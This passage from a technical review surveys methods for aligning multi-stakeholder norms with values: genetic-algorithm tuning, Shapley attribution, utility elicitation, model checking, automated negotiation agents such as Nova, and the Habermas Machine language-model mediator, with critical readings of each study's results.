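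The researchers defined two values by the state of the society after ten steps. Equality is 1 − 2G, where G is the Gini index of wealth inequality. Fairness is 2P − 1, where P is the proportion of evaders who end up in the poorest group. Both range from −1 to 1. The researchers searched for the best settings for each value with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines the best candidates found so far. They scored each candidate by its average over 500 simulated runs.

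| | Tuned for equality | Tuned for fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Tax rates, poorest to richest group | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27% | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66% |
| Shares of the fund, poorest to richest group | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13% | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9% |
| Chance of catching an evader | 44% | 45% |
| Extra fine | 61% | 56% |
| Equality score | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Fairness score | −0.28 | 0.93 |

The search found norms that score well on the formulas, but they have side effects that few people would call fair. Evaders who escape detection tend to become rich, so the norms tuned for fairness tax the richest groups heavily and send much of the money to the middle groups. About 96 per cent of evaders end up in the poorest group, but most law-abiding agents also fall into the lower half of the original wealth range. The fairness formula measures only where the evaders end up, so the harm to law-abiding agents doesn't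 lower the score.

The equality norms improve fairness compared with having no taxes, though much less than norms designed for fairness do. They score −0.28 for fairness, whereas with no taxes about a fifth of the evaders would be in the poorest group by chance, for a score of about −0.6. Montes and Sierra conclude from the −0.28 that pursuing equality is detrimental to fairness, but this depends on what the norms are compared with.

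They define a set of norms' compatibility with several values as its lowest score on any of them. By this measure, the fairness norms are the better compromise, at 0.60 against −0.28. The 2022 article adds a search for the norms that maximize this lowest score. Riad, Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023) also tune norms for several values at once, in societies whose agents differ.

### Crediting individual norms

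A designer may want to know which norms are responsible for a good result. Montes and Sierra borrow the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a group's winnings among its members. It averages the improvement a norm brings over every order in which the norms could be introduced. For norm i in a set of n norms,

φᵢ = Σ over sets N′ without i of [|N′|! (n − |N′| − 1)! / n!] × [A(N′ with i) − A(N′)]

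where A is the alignment score and |N′| is the number of norms in N′.

Suppose a hospital's privacy score is 0 without rules, 0.2 with logging alone, 0 with penalties alone (since nobody can identify offenders) and 0.6 with both. Logging adds 0.2 if it is introduced first and 0.6 if it is introduced second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.4. Penalties add 0 if introduced first and 0.4 if introduced second, so their Shapley value is 0.2.

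To remove a norm from the tax society, the researchers reset its numbers to a baseline with no taxes, no detection, no fines and equal redistribution.

| Norm | Contribution to equality | Contribution to fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Tax rates | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Redistribution | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| Catching evaders | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| Fines | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Total | 0.62 | 1.51 |

Apart from small errors, each total equals the overall improvement over the baseline. For equality, an unregulated society scores about 0.33, and adding the total of 0.62 gives the final score of 0.95. Almost all of the improvement comes from the tax rates, so a government interested only in equality might consider dropping the fines.

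That would be a risky conclusion to draw about real people. The simulated evaders never respond to punishment, so fines take their money but can't deter them. The Shapley values measure each norm's effect in the model, so they also reflect the model's mistakes.

### One utility function for several stakeholders

Designers of self-adaptive systems, which change their own behaviour while running, often give the software a utility function to maximise instead of explicit norms. *Defining Utility Functions for Multi-Stakeholder Self-Adaptive Systems* (Wohlrab and Garlan, 2021) describes how several stakeholders can set the function's weights. Its example is a robot that has to balance three quality attributes, or measurable properties: safety, speed and energy use.

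Each stakeholder compares the attributes in pairs on a scale from 1 (equally preferred) to 9 (extremely preferred). A technique called the Analytic Hierarchy Process finds the weights that best fit the answers. Someone who rates safety 7 against speed and 9 against energy, and the other two as equal, gets weights of about 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The function for a plan p is then

U(p) = 0.8 × safety(p) + 0.1 × speed(p) + 0.1 × energy(p)

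where each term is the plan's utility on that attribute.

The software checks whether each stakeholder's answers are consistent. It then measures agreement between the stakeholders' rankings with Kendall's coefficient W, which runs from 0 to 1. If agreement is too low, stakeholders exchange reasons and revise their answers. The final weights are an average of all the stakeholders' weights, in which some stakeholders can count more than others.

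Wohlrab and Garlan (2022), in *A negotiation support system for defining utility functions for multi-stakeholder self-adaptive systems*, accept a W of 0.3 or more. This is a low bar, because stakeholders can meet it without agreeing on which value comes first. For example, W is 0.44 if the administration ranks safety first, then privacy, then security; the legal department ranks privacy first, then safety, then security; and the agency ranks safety first, then security, then privacy.

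In the 2021 paper, Wohlrab and Garlan warn that stakeholders may over-rate some attributes to counter other people's preferences. This works when weights are averaged. Suppose each hospital party's honest weights are again 0.6 for its preferred value and 0.2 for each of the others, so that every value averages one third. If the legal department claims to prefer privacy "extremely" to both other values, its reported weight for privacy rises to 0.82 and the average to 0.41. The consistency check won't catch this, because the exaggerated answers are perfectly consistent. If all three parties exaggerate equally, the averages return to one third, so a party loses influence only if it answers honestly while others exaggerate.

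They also point out that stakeholders can't trade away legal requirements, and the 2022 version of the tool lets them set hard limits. In a trial, 14 academics each played the end user of a robot, who wanted a speed of at least 2 metres per second. The researcher played a safety expert who wanted at most 1. The tool gave the end user more authority over speed, and some participants used that authority to delete the safety limit. Most negotiated instead, but Wohlrab and Garlan expect people with a real stake to insist more strongly on their positions.

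### Checking the result

A set of norms can have the highest score and still fail in use. In model checking, software explores every state that a formal model of the system can reach and tests whether a required property always holds. The hospital might require that

always: a physician opens a record ⇒ the patient has consented or there is an emergency

If the property fails, the software produces a sequence of events that violates it. For example, a physician shares a record during an emergency, and a colleague opens it again the next day because the access never expired. The designer can then add a time limit on access.

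Model checking can also find conflicts that norm selection misses. Serramia and colleagues' constraints exclude only pairs of norms that the designer has marked as incompatible. Suppose physicians must log a reason before opening a record, get a colleague's approval, and start treatment within five minutes. If logging takes two minutes and approval takes four, physicians can follow any two of these rules but not all three.

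The guarantee covers only the model. If nurses share passwords and the model assumes they don't, the proof doesn't apply to the real hospital. Designers also have to leave things out because models grow quickly. 20 yes-or-no facts can combine in about a million ways, and 40 in about a trillion.

Simulation can estimate quantities such as the average delay to treatment and can include agents with complicated behaviour. But it samples possible runs instead of covering them all, so it can miss rare failures. If 500 independent runs produce no failure, the designer can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.6 per cent. In a hospital with 10,000 emergencies a year, that still allows up to about 60 failures.

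Norms tuned in a simulator also need testing under different assumptions, because the search may have fitted them to the simulator's quirks. For the tax society, one test is to add evaders who start paying when fines rise. Simulation can also help stakeholders. Wohlrab and Garlan suggest showing them how the robot's path would change if they changed a preference, which is easier to judge than a weight of 0.4.

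### What the calculation takes for granted

Anyone with the same inputs can repeat the calculation of the best norms and see which input would change the answer, which is rarely possible with a committee's compromise. But most of the controversy is over the inputs. Serramia and colleagues assume that the designer knows the society's value system, how each norm affects each value, and which norms are candidates. A review of ethical agents, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), similarly notes that several approaches don't clearly specify how they obtain their moral values.

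Selection can only choose from the rules on the list. If the hospital lists only permitting emergency sharing and prohibiting it, the software will never propose sharing for 24 hours followed by a notice to the patient. Parametric methods can find the best number of hours, but only if someone has already thought of a time limit. Serramia and colleagues also expect every candidate to be acceptable on its own. The legal department might reject emergency sharing, so the parties could be arguing about the list before any calculation starts.

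Disagreement about values also gives more power to whoever scores the norms. When the hospital parties' priorities conflict so much that aggregation gives every value the same weight, the weights no longer favour any norm. With equal weights for safety and privacy, permitting emergency sharing wins 0.3 to −0.3 only because of the designer's scores. Each party could instead score the norms separately. If they all get the same norms, the hospital can adopt them. If emergency sharing wins only with the administration's scores, the parties know which rule they still have to negotiate.

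## Automated negotiation over norms

Once the parties know which rules they disagree about, their software agents can bargain over them. Each agent proposes rules that suit the party it represents, then makes concessions until the others accept or time runs out. Each party can refuse a rule it finds intolerable, and nobody has to collect everyone's scores and calculate a result.

### Issues, offers and deadlines

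A negotiation covers one or more issues, each with several possible settings, and an outcome is one setting for each issue. Aydoğan and colleagues tested Nova, their negotiation framework, on a rule about government access to patient records. The instructions gave participants three options for whom the rule covers, a choice between permitting and prohibiting, nine combinations of action and record type, and six conditions, for a total of 3 × 2 × 9 × 6 = 324 possible rules.

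A negotiation protocol sets out who may do what and when. *Alternating Offers Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (Aydoğan, Festen and colleagues, 2017) describes the stacked alternating offers protocol, in which one party opens with an offer. The next party can accept it, make a counteroffer or end the talks for everyone by walking away. An offer becomes the agreement if all the other parties accept it before a shared deadline. If the hospital administration makes an offer, the legal department accepts it and the government agency makes a counteroffer, the legal department's acceptance lapses and it has to consider the new offer. In another protocol from the chapter, every party submits an offer and then all vote on each one. Nobody can walk away, but the talks can still run out of time.

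Most agents concede as the deadline approaches, which means they move to offers they like less than their previous ones. In 1998, Peyman Faratin, Carles Sierra and Nick Jennings described a family of time-dependent strategies, in which the agent calculates the utility it should currently demand. A common version is

target(t) = u_min + (u_max − u_min) × (1 − (t/T)^(1/β))

where t is the time used so far, T is the deadline, u_max is the utility of the agent's best outcome and u_min is the least it will accept. The parameter β sets how early the agent gives ground. The table shows the targets of three agents whose utilities run from a minimum of 0.4 to a maximum of 1.

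| Strategy | 10% of time used | 50% of time used | 90% of time used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boulware, or tough (β = 0.2) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| Linear (β = 1) | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Conceder (β = 5) | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.41 |

A tough agent does well against one that concedes early, but two tough agents may still be far apart when time runs out.

The agent also needs a rule for accepting offers. The most common one is to accept any offer at least as good for its principal as the counteroffer it is about to make. An agent about to propose a norm worth 0.70 to its principal would therefore accept one worth 0.72.

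The other parties' preferences are usually unknown, so many agents build an opponent model from the offers they receive. One simple heuristic is to treat an issue as important to a party if the party rarely changes its position on it. If the agency insists on permission but keeps varying the conditions, the hospital's agent can grant permission and bargain over the conditions. A party that knows about the heuristic can exploit it by holding firm on something it hardly cares about, then trading it for a real concession.

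### Pareto efficiency and the Nash bargaining solution

An agreement is Pareto efficient if no other outcome would make one party better off without making another worse off. Of the three hospital specifications scored earlier, committee approval fails this test, because every party prefers access by case. The other two pass, so choosing between them requires another criterion.

The mathematician John Nash proposed a way to choose in 1950. Let u_i(x) be party i's utility for outcome x, and let d_i be its utility if the talks fail. The Nash bargaining solution is the outcome that maximises the product of everyone's gains:

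(u₁(x) − d₁) × (u₂(x) − d₂) × … × (u_n(x) − d_n)

It is limited to outcomes that leave nobody worse off than if the negotiation failed. The table lists the scores of the administration, the legal department and the agency, in that order.

| Specification | Scores | Product if failure is worth 0 to each party | Product if failure is worth 2, 5 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency sharing only | 9, 8, 1 | 72 | 7 × 3 × 1 = 21 |
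| Committee approval | 3, 3, 3 | 27 | The legal department would walk away |
| Emergency sharing and access by case | 7, 4, 5 | 140 | The legal department would walk away |

The last column describes a hospital whose existing rules already protect privacy well. Because the legal department can accept a failed negotiation, the Nash solution shifts to the specification the department likes best, and the agency gets almost nothing. The solution therefore reflects bargaining power, and a party with a poor fallback may reasonably object to calling it fair.

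Nash proved that, if the parties can also agree on lotteries between outcomes, his solution is the only one with four properties. It is Pareto efficient, it treats parties in identical positions alike, it doesn't change if someone removes outcomes that weren't chosen, and it doesn't change if a party rescales its utilities. Because of the last property, the administration can't change the winner by multiplying all its scores by ten, as it could if the hospital added up the parties' scores. The parties still need cardinal utilities, but nobody has to decide how one party's points compare with another's.

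Researchers mostly use these ideas to judge agreements afterwards, when they know all the utilities. The agents themselves have to bargain without that information.

### Interests behind positions

Agents that only trade offers may miss an agreement that would satisfy everyone. In *Getting to Yes*, Roger Fisher, William Ury and Bruce Patton advise negotiators to look for the interests behind people's demands. Suppose the agency demands access to all patient records, and the hospital refuses. If the agency only needs to find out quickly whether a suspect has received treatment, the hospital could offer a service that answers this question within an hour and keep its records closed.

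Murukannaiah and colleagues drew on this idea in the 2020 agenda, arguing that satisfying stakeholders' "imputed" goals is better than giving them what they ask for. That is risky when software imputes the goals, because it may get them wrong. The agency might have legal reasons for demanding the full record, for example to use it as evidence. An agent can avoid the problem by presenting its guess as an offer, which the other party can refuse.

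### CP-nets

A party's preference on one issue can depend on how another is settled. CP-nets, which Craig Boutilier and colleagues described in 2004, record such conditional preferences without numbers. Suppose the administration would rather give access to one officer than to the whole agency, all else being equal. The administration prefers that the officer present a case, which is quick, if only one officer has access, but it prefers to require a warrant if the whole agency does.

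These statements are enough to rank all four outcomes. Each arrow changes one issue and leads to an outcome that the administration prefers:

agency with a case → agency with a warrant → officer with a warrant → officer with a case

CP-nets often leave some outcomes unranked, however. If the administration always preferred a warrant to a case, the best outcome would be an officer with a warrant and the worst would be the agency with a case. The CP-net couldn't rank the other two against each other, because each is better on one issue and worse on the other. An agent that needs a complete ranking can score each outcome by counting the steps on the longest path to it from the worst outcome, a heuristic Nova also uses. Both middle outcomes are one step above the worst, so the agent would treat them as equal, even if the administration cared far more about who has access than about the paperwork.

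### When to question the user

An agent that is unsure what its user wants can ask during a negotiation, but answering takes the user's time. Baarslag and Kaisers (2017), in *The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation*, designed an agent that asks only when the expected improvement in the deal outweighs the bother of answering.

In their example, Alice's home energy system can offer her neighbour two deals, one after the other. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, letting the neighbour use her battery now is worth 0.7 to Alice, and supplying energy 15 minutes from now is worth between 0.5 and 1, with an average of 0.75. The system should offer the future energy first, because it can still offer the battery if the neighbour refuses.

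The agent could ask Alice whether the later deal is worth more than 0.75 to her. If she says yes, the plan stays the same, but if she says no, the expected value of that deal falls to 0.625 and the agent should offer the battery first. If the neighbour would accept the battery deal with probability 0.8 and the later deal with probability 0.5, asking raises Alice's expected result from 0.655 to 0.670, so it is worthwhile only if the burden of answering is less than 0.015. If the battery deal were worth 0.6 to her, neither answer would change the order of the offers, so asking would not help.

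The value of an answer also depends on what the other side will accept. An agent has no reason to ask the legal department about a rule that the agency would never accept, even if the answer would reveal a lot about the department's values.

Baarslag and Kaisers tested their agent in three standard negotiation scenarios with up to ten offers. At every cost per question, it did better than an agent that chose questions to reduce its uncertainty as much as possible. It also did significantly better than an agent that asked nothing, when a question cost less than 6 per cent of the best possible result. The conditions were easy, since the simulated users always answered truthfully and the simulated opponent made no offers of its own. The agent considers only one question at a time, so it can miss pairs of questions that are useful only together. *Querying user preferences in automated negotiation*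 (2024) assumes that a user's utility depends on a fixed set of unknown numbers. If those numbers are value weights, one answer can inform the agent about many outcomes.

### How Nova reasons about norms

Nova uses the stacked alternating offers protocol and the common acceptance rule, but its offers are sets of norms. The agent uses an ontology, a structured description of the domain, to determine how a change to a norm would affect its principal's values. It has no table of utilities for possible norms.

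The ontology arranges roles in a hierarchy, so that a physician is a kind of hospital staff member. It also records whether a proposition promotes a value, demotes it, or is preferable to another proposition with respect to it. For example, obtaining consent promotes privacy. Written consent is better than verbal consent for privacy because it stays on record, while verbal consent is better for patient safety because it is easier to get in an emergency. The agents share a public vocabulary, and each keeps its own value judgements in a private ontology.

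From these statements, the agent works out the effect of a whole norm. A commitment or authorization promotes a value if its consequent promotes the value and is preferable to its antecedent in that respect. A duty to log out after using a shared computer therefore promotes privacy. The test is reversed for prohibitions, so a rule barring physicians from the records of patients they aren't treating demotes safety, because access to records promotes it. The definitions don't specify how to compare a consequent with the antecedent "true", which many of the paper's own examples use, so anyone implementing them has to decide how to do this.

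An agent can revise a norm in three ways.

| Revision | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The subject or object | Access for one officer instead of the whole agency |
| Proposition | The antecedent or consequent | Access only in national security cases instead of at any time |
| Type | Commitment, prohibition or authorization | A prohibition on access instead of an authorization |

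To score a revision, the agent adds the weight of each value the revision helps and subtracts the weight of each value it harms. Suppose the hospital weights privacy at 0.7 and national security at 0.3. Narrowing access from the whole agency to one officer helps privacy and harms national security, so the hospital scores it 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4. An agency with the opposite weights scores it −0.4.

The agent starts from the other party's first offer and repeatedly applies revisions with positive scores. This produces a norm-value graph whose nodes are possible offers and whose arrows are improvements. An offer's score is the highest total score of any path leading to it. If the agency opens by demanding unrestricted access, limiting access to one officer and then to national security cases gives the hospital a score of 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8.

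The scores don't reflect how much a revision helps or harms a value. A revision that barely improves privacy still gains the full 0.7, and one that severely hinders investigations loses only 0.3. The scores also depend on how finely the ontology is divided. If it listed a department and a team between the agency and the officer, the same narrowing could take three steps and score 1.2 instead of 0.4. Whoever builds the ontology can therefore influence the negotiation without changing the weights.

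### Choosing a counteroffer

Nova's agent chooses its counteroffers by depth, the number of steps from the start of the graph. It begins with the deepest offers, which it most prefers, and moves to shallower ones as time passes. Among the offers at the target depth, it keeps those with the highest score, then picks the one most similar to the other party's latest offer.

The printed formula for the target depth doesn't match this description. It reads

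target depth = maximum depth × t_c / t_d

where the paper defines t_c as the current time and t_d as the deadline. An agent that followed it would open with its worst offer and become more demanding. The formula gives the intended behaviour only if t_c is the time remaining. The difference is clear for a graph with a maximum depth of 10 and a five-minute deadline.

| Minutes elapsed | Target depth as printed | Target depth with time remaining |
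|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 |

This is probably a notation error, because the text describes the agent as conceding over time. Anyone reimplementing Nova should use the version with time remaining.

A stubborn opponent could exploit even the corrected rule by opening with an extreme demand and waiting. At the deadline the target depth is 0, the level of the opponent's opening offer, and the published strategy sets no minimum that the agent must insist on. Aydoğan and colleagues point out that an extreme opening leads the agent to concede more slowly, because it gives the agent more improvements to explore, but that only delays the problem. A hospital would need to add a minimum, such as never granting access without a case.

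### A negotiation in four turns

The paper's sample negotiation involves a government agency that puts national security first and a hospital administration that puts privacy first. (Here the administration takes over the legal department's usual priority.)

| Turn | Party | Offer | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agency | The whole agency may access patient records at any time | None (opening offer) |
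| 2 | Hospital | The agency may not access patient records | Type |
| 3 | Agency | The whole agency may access patient records in national security cases | Type and proposition |
| 4 | Hospital | One officer may access patient records in national security cases | Actor |

The agency makes a concession in its second offer by adding a condition, but the offer is still much better for national security than the hospital's prohibition. The hospital then drops the prohibition and narrows who gets access. Neither party started with the final norm. Unlike methods that select from a list of complete norms, Nova needs only the role of officer and the condition in its ontology.

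### The experiment with students

Aydoğan and colleagues recruited 16 computer science students to play the agency against software representing the hospital. Each student negotiated over a single norm for up to five minutes, choosing its parts from drop-down menus. In the "challenging" setting, seven students had to obtain unrestricted access. In the "concession" setting, nine students could settle for access by one officer who presents a national security case.

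Every student faced both Nova and a baseline agent without knowing which was which. Like Nova, the baseline started with its best offers, but it conceded one step per turn regardless of the time left and chose at random among offers at the same depth. Welfare was the average of the two parties' scores for the agreement.

| Average | Challenging: Nova | Challenging: baseline | Concession: Nova | Concession: baseline |
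|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare (0 to 1) | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Rounds | 8.71 | 11 | 8.56 | 9.78 |
| Student's rating of the agreement (0 to 10) | 6.43 | 3.71 | 7.78 | 4.56 |
| Collaboration (1 to 7) | 4.50 | 3.21 | 4.78 | 3.33 |
| Transparency (1 to 7) | 4.86 | 4.71 | 4.78 | 4.00 |

Nova did better on every average, but the differences in welfare (p = 0.08 and 0.09) and in the number of rounds (p = 0.27 and 0.37) were not statistically significant. Students rated their agreements significantly higher with Nova only in the concession setting, where they also found it significantly more collaborative and more transparent. In the challenging setting, one student gave Nova a 1 and the baseline a 10 for similar agreements, which had a large effect in a group of seven.

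The paper's abstract says that Nova "reaches better agreements" faster than the baseline, but the welfare figures suggest that it reached more agreements, not better ones. In each setting, three students failed to reach a deal with the baseline. If the baseline's average welfare counts failed talks as zero, its four deals in the challenging setting averaged 0.28 × 7/4 = 0.49, and its six in the concession setting averaged 0.33 × 9/6 = 0.50. Nova's average was 0.50 in both. Averages near 0.5 are expected wherever two parties with opposite preferences settle, because whatever one gains the other loses. Reaching a deal more often is still an advantage, since failure left both sides with nothing.

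The averages also don't show how each side did. Talks with the baseline often went back and forth between authorizations and prohibitions for 10 to 15 rounds, then ended in a prohibition or no deal. Most talks with Nova ended in an authorization, which the students were told to seek. That may explain much of their satisfaction. The hospital, which the software was supposed to represent, might have preferred the prohibitions, but the paper doesn't report the hospital's scores separately.

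Every student was also instructed to negotiate with Nova first and the baseline second. Some may have been bored or impatient by the second round, which would favour Nova, while practice could have helped them against the baseline. Having half the students start with each agent would have balanced these effects.

### From one norm to a specification

An offer in Nova can contain many norms, but the experiment involved two parties, two values and one norm. Larger packages would make negotiation more useful because parties could trade across norms. For example, the hospital might grant officers quicker access if the agency agreed to log every search and notify patients afterwards. But the graph grows quickly with each added norm. If each norm has 324 versions, two norms have more than 100,000 combinations and three have about 34 million. A third party could also veto offers, and an offer that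 moved towards the agency could lose the legal department's support. Offers also leave out technical capabilities, although the 2020 agenda called for each offer to be a complete specification.

Someone also has to build the ontology by hand. For every proposition the parties might use, it must record which values the proposition promotes or demotes and how it compares with the alternatives. Stakeholders often dispute these judgements, as when the administration and the legal department mean different things by privacy. A private ontology lets each party keep its own view, but someone has to elicit that view first.

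Aydoğan and colleagues stress that their agent needs no predefined utility function. However, it scores offers by adding up numerical weights assigned to each value, so the preferences are still cardinal. The principal benefits by having to provide only a few weights and some qualitative judgements, instead of a score for each of 324 norms. With two values, the exact weights matter little, because weights of 0.7 and 0.3 favour the same revision as weights of 0.9 and 0.1 whenever the values conflict.

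The 2020 agenda was meant for parties with similar value preferences, whereas the experiment tested parties with opposed ones. The results are encouraging for this harder case, but the case of similar preferences remains untested. For example, two hospital departments that both put privacy first might want different consent procedures, and reasoning about values could lead them to a procedure that both prefer. Average welfare could then rise well above 0.5, and the gap between better and worse strategies could be larger.

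### Negotiating while the system runs

Nova helps parties agree on a standing rule, while other researchers have software negotiate each time a conflict arises. Memon, Filippone and colleagues (2025) tested this second approach in *RobEthiChor* on pairs of real robots competing for a shared resource. In their airport example, two robots are escorting passengers in wheelchairs to an elevator that has room for only one. One passenger, Alice, has a leg injury, and the other, Bob, is elderly and about to miss his flight.

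Each passenger has an ethical profile, a set of grades for principles such as giving precedence to injured people. Alice grades precedence for the elderly at 2, for the injured at 3 and for people in an emergency at 5. Bob's robot first discloses only that he is elderly. Alice's robot refuses because her grade for elderly people, 2, is lower than the 3 for her own injury. It then discloses her injury, and Bob's robot also refuses. When Bob's robot adds that he is about to miss his flight, his total under Alice's grades rises to 2 + 5 = 7, and her robot lets him go first. Because the robots disclose one fact at a time, they reveal no more about their users than the negotiation requires.

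Memon and colleagues wrote profiles for ten fictional people and had the robots negotiate on behalf of all 45 pairs, four times each in an airport and a hospital scenario. The robots reached agreement in 77.8 per cent of the airport runs and 73.3 per cent of the hospital runs, in an average of 0.67 seconds. If neither robot gave way, a fallback such as first come, first served would decide. Every result matched what the researchers had worked out by hand from the profiles, which confirms that the software follows its own rule. Only a study with real passengers could show whether they would accept the outcome.

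The robots cannot compromise in these negotiations, because one passenger has to go first. They exchange reasons, and each applies its own user's grades to them. This rewards selfish profiles, because a user who gives top grades to their own conditions and zero to everyone else's will never give way, and will either win or leave the decision to the fallback. False claims would also help, unless the robot can check them, for example by scanning a boarding pass.

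*A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method for a single robot that someone interrupts while it is helping another person. The robot negotiates for both users, making offers for one and judging them by the other's profile. In simulation, its decisions matched the expected results in all 90 cases (45 pairs of fictional users, with each user interrupting the other once), and each decision took about 1 to 1.6 seconds. Because the robot already holds both profiles, it could simply compare the totals. The exchange of offers mainly provides a record of reasons the robot can use to explain its decision.

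The tests covered only two users at a time. For larger groups, Reichert and colleagues suggest running several two-party negotiations and combining the results, but they leave how to combine them for future work. Any method would have to handle the kind of cycle Condorcet described, in which Alice gives way to Bob, Bob to Carol, and Carol to Alice.

*The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, a research agenda that offers no concrete solution, describes a still harder problem. A drone that monitors the environment must balance data quality against residents' privacy and disturbance to wildlife, within aviation law. The acceptable balance may change with the season, the place or local opinion, so the paper proposes that designers specify how the drone should learn and update people's preferences instead of fixing them in advance. It also asks how to include people who are affected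 but don't take part in the negotiation, without making the process too slow to use. Residents under the flight path may have no agent, and the wildlife has none, so someone must decide who will negotiate for them and what that representative may concede.

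## Mediators and language models that help people agree on rules

People who have no software agent, or prefer to speak for themselves, can use a mediator, who drafts rules and revises them in response to objections. Language models can now do some of this drafting, for small groups and for consultations with a thousand people.

### Earlier help for human negotiators

In *Getting to Yes*, Fisher, Ury and Patton recommend that a mediator work from a single draft. The mediator asks each party about its interests, writes a rough text and revises it in response to their criticisms. Nobody has to accept anything until the mediator can't improve the text. At Camp David in 1978, American mediators went through 23 drafts in 13 days before Egypt and Israel agreed. In the hospital, the legal department could criticise the mediator's text without making concessions to the agency.

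Mark Klein and colleagues automated the idea in 2003. Their software mediator makes a random change to a draft contract and keeps it if both parties' agents vote for it. Agents that sometimes accepted a slightly worse draft early on ended up with better contracts than agents that refused every loss. But a stubborn agent did best against a flexible one, so each party had a reason to be stubborn, even though two stubborn agents both did worse than two flexible ones.

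In WinWin, which the software engineer Barry Boehm and colleagues developed in the 1990s, the stakeholders of a software project enter the conditions that would make it a success for them, flag conflicts between these conditions, propose options and record agreements. They finish when the agreements cover every condition and no conflict remains open. The Pocket Negotiator, from Catholijn Jonker and colleagues at Delft University of Technology, helps a single party. It elicits the user's preferences, estimates the other side's and suggests offers. The user decides what to send, whereas Nova's agent makes offers and concessions itself. WinWin and the Pocket Negotiator both require people to divide their dispute into separate issues and options, but a language model can start from whatever they write.

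### How the Habermas Machine works

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a language-model mediator in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. Groups of about five people consider a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, without talking to each other:

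1. Each person privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A language model drafts 16 candidate group statements from these opinions.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, based on that person's opinion.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The software repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several statements.
5. The participants rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
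6. Each person privately criticises the winning statement. The software drafts revised statements, the participants rank them, and finally they choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The process takes about 15 minutes per question. The voting rule, the Schulze method, can pick a winner even when majority preferences form the kind of cycle Condorcet described. For example, nine people might prefer statement A to B by 7 to 2, B to C by 6 to 3, and C to A by 5 to 4. The method overrides the narrowest majority, so A wins. The method also stops near-identical statements from splitting the vote, which is useful when one language model writes all the candidates.

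The software keeps each person's predicted ranking separate until the simulated election, unlike standard reward learning, which in effect ranks answers by their Borda scores. An earlier system used predicted approval scores, and its designers tried both maximising total approval and protecting the most dissatisfied person. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that using such scores requires them to be comparable between people and may reward exaggeration. They also report that the simulated election contributed more than any other part of the software to people's endorsement of its statements.

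### What the experiments found

To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 439 people in 75 groups. One member of each group was trained to act as the mediator and promised a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human's 44 per cent. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but people endorsed them more strongly even after the researchers adjusted for length. However, the human mediators were amateurs and the comparison left out the critique stage, so a professional with time to redraft might do better.

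According to the article's summary, outside judges gave the machine higher ratings for "perceived fairness", but the detailed results are more mixed. The 155 judges found its statements clearer and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the group's opinions fairly or included the minority view.

Criticism improved the statements. In three experiments with 1,692 people, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64 to 68 per cent of the time. They might have favoured it just because it came later and they had put work into it. To test this, the researchers had another 245 people write critiques and then rank statements, some of which took the critiques into account and some of which ignored them. People ranked the statements that took the critiques into account higher.

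The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share of a group from the larger side's. A group split three to two scores 20 points, and one split four to one scores 60. After deliberation, the average score rose by about 8 points, equivalent to one person joining the majority in one of every five groups split three to two. In the first of the three experiments, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23 to 39 per cent. Groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions didn't converge. But groups that preferred a human mediator's statement converged about as much as those using the machine, so the benefit may come from mediation in general.

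The machine's statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. Minorities made up 29 per cent of divided groups on average, and in an analysis of the text, their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. People's own views still moved towards the majority position more often than towards the minority's.

In a final test, 200 people representative of the UK population discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions. Agreement that Britain should try to reduce its prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Views on Brexit did not change.

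### Criticisms of AI mediation

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several published criticisms. Volpe argues that Habermas never made consensus the goal of deliberation, so a machine that optimises for it may conflict with his theory. Palomo Hernández points out that the training data, the target and the voting rule all reflect choices about what deliberation is for. Oleart and Palomo Hernández add that treating political conflict as a technical problem takes the politics out of it. The objection to seeking consensus is weaker for a hospital, which has to settle on one disclosure rule even if its departments disagree. Palomo Hernández's point about design choices still applies fully, because whoever configures the mediator makes those choices for everyone.

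The participants also never meet. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic participation, and private exchanges with software do little to strengthen them. The machine doesn't provide information or check facts either. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) describes it as a tool for people who are already informed. If all the hospital's departments misunderstood the law on consent, the machine could help them agree on an illegal rule.

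In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that predicted rankings may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express their views. Because these rankings serve as votes, the errors could misrepresent what those people want. They also worry that large groups might get bland statements. They suggest splitting 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then repeating the process with the tables' statements. This would make the process easier to check, but it could hurt minorities. If a tenth of the residents share a view, they might be spread out one to a table, and their view could disappear before the second round.

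### Several statements instead of one

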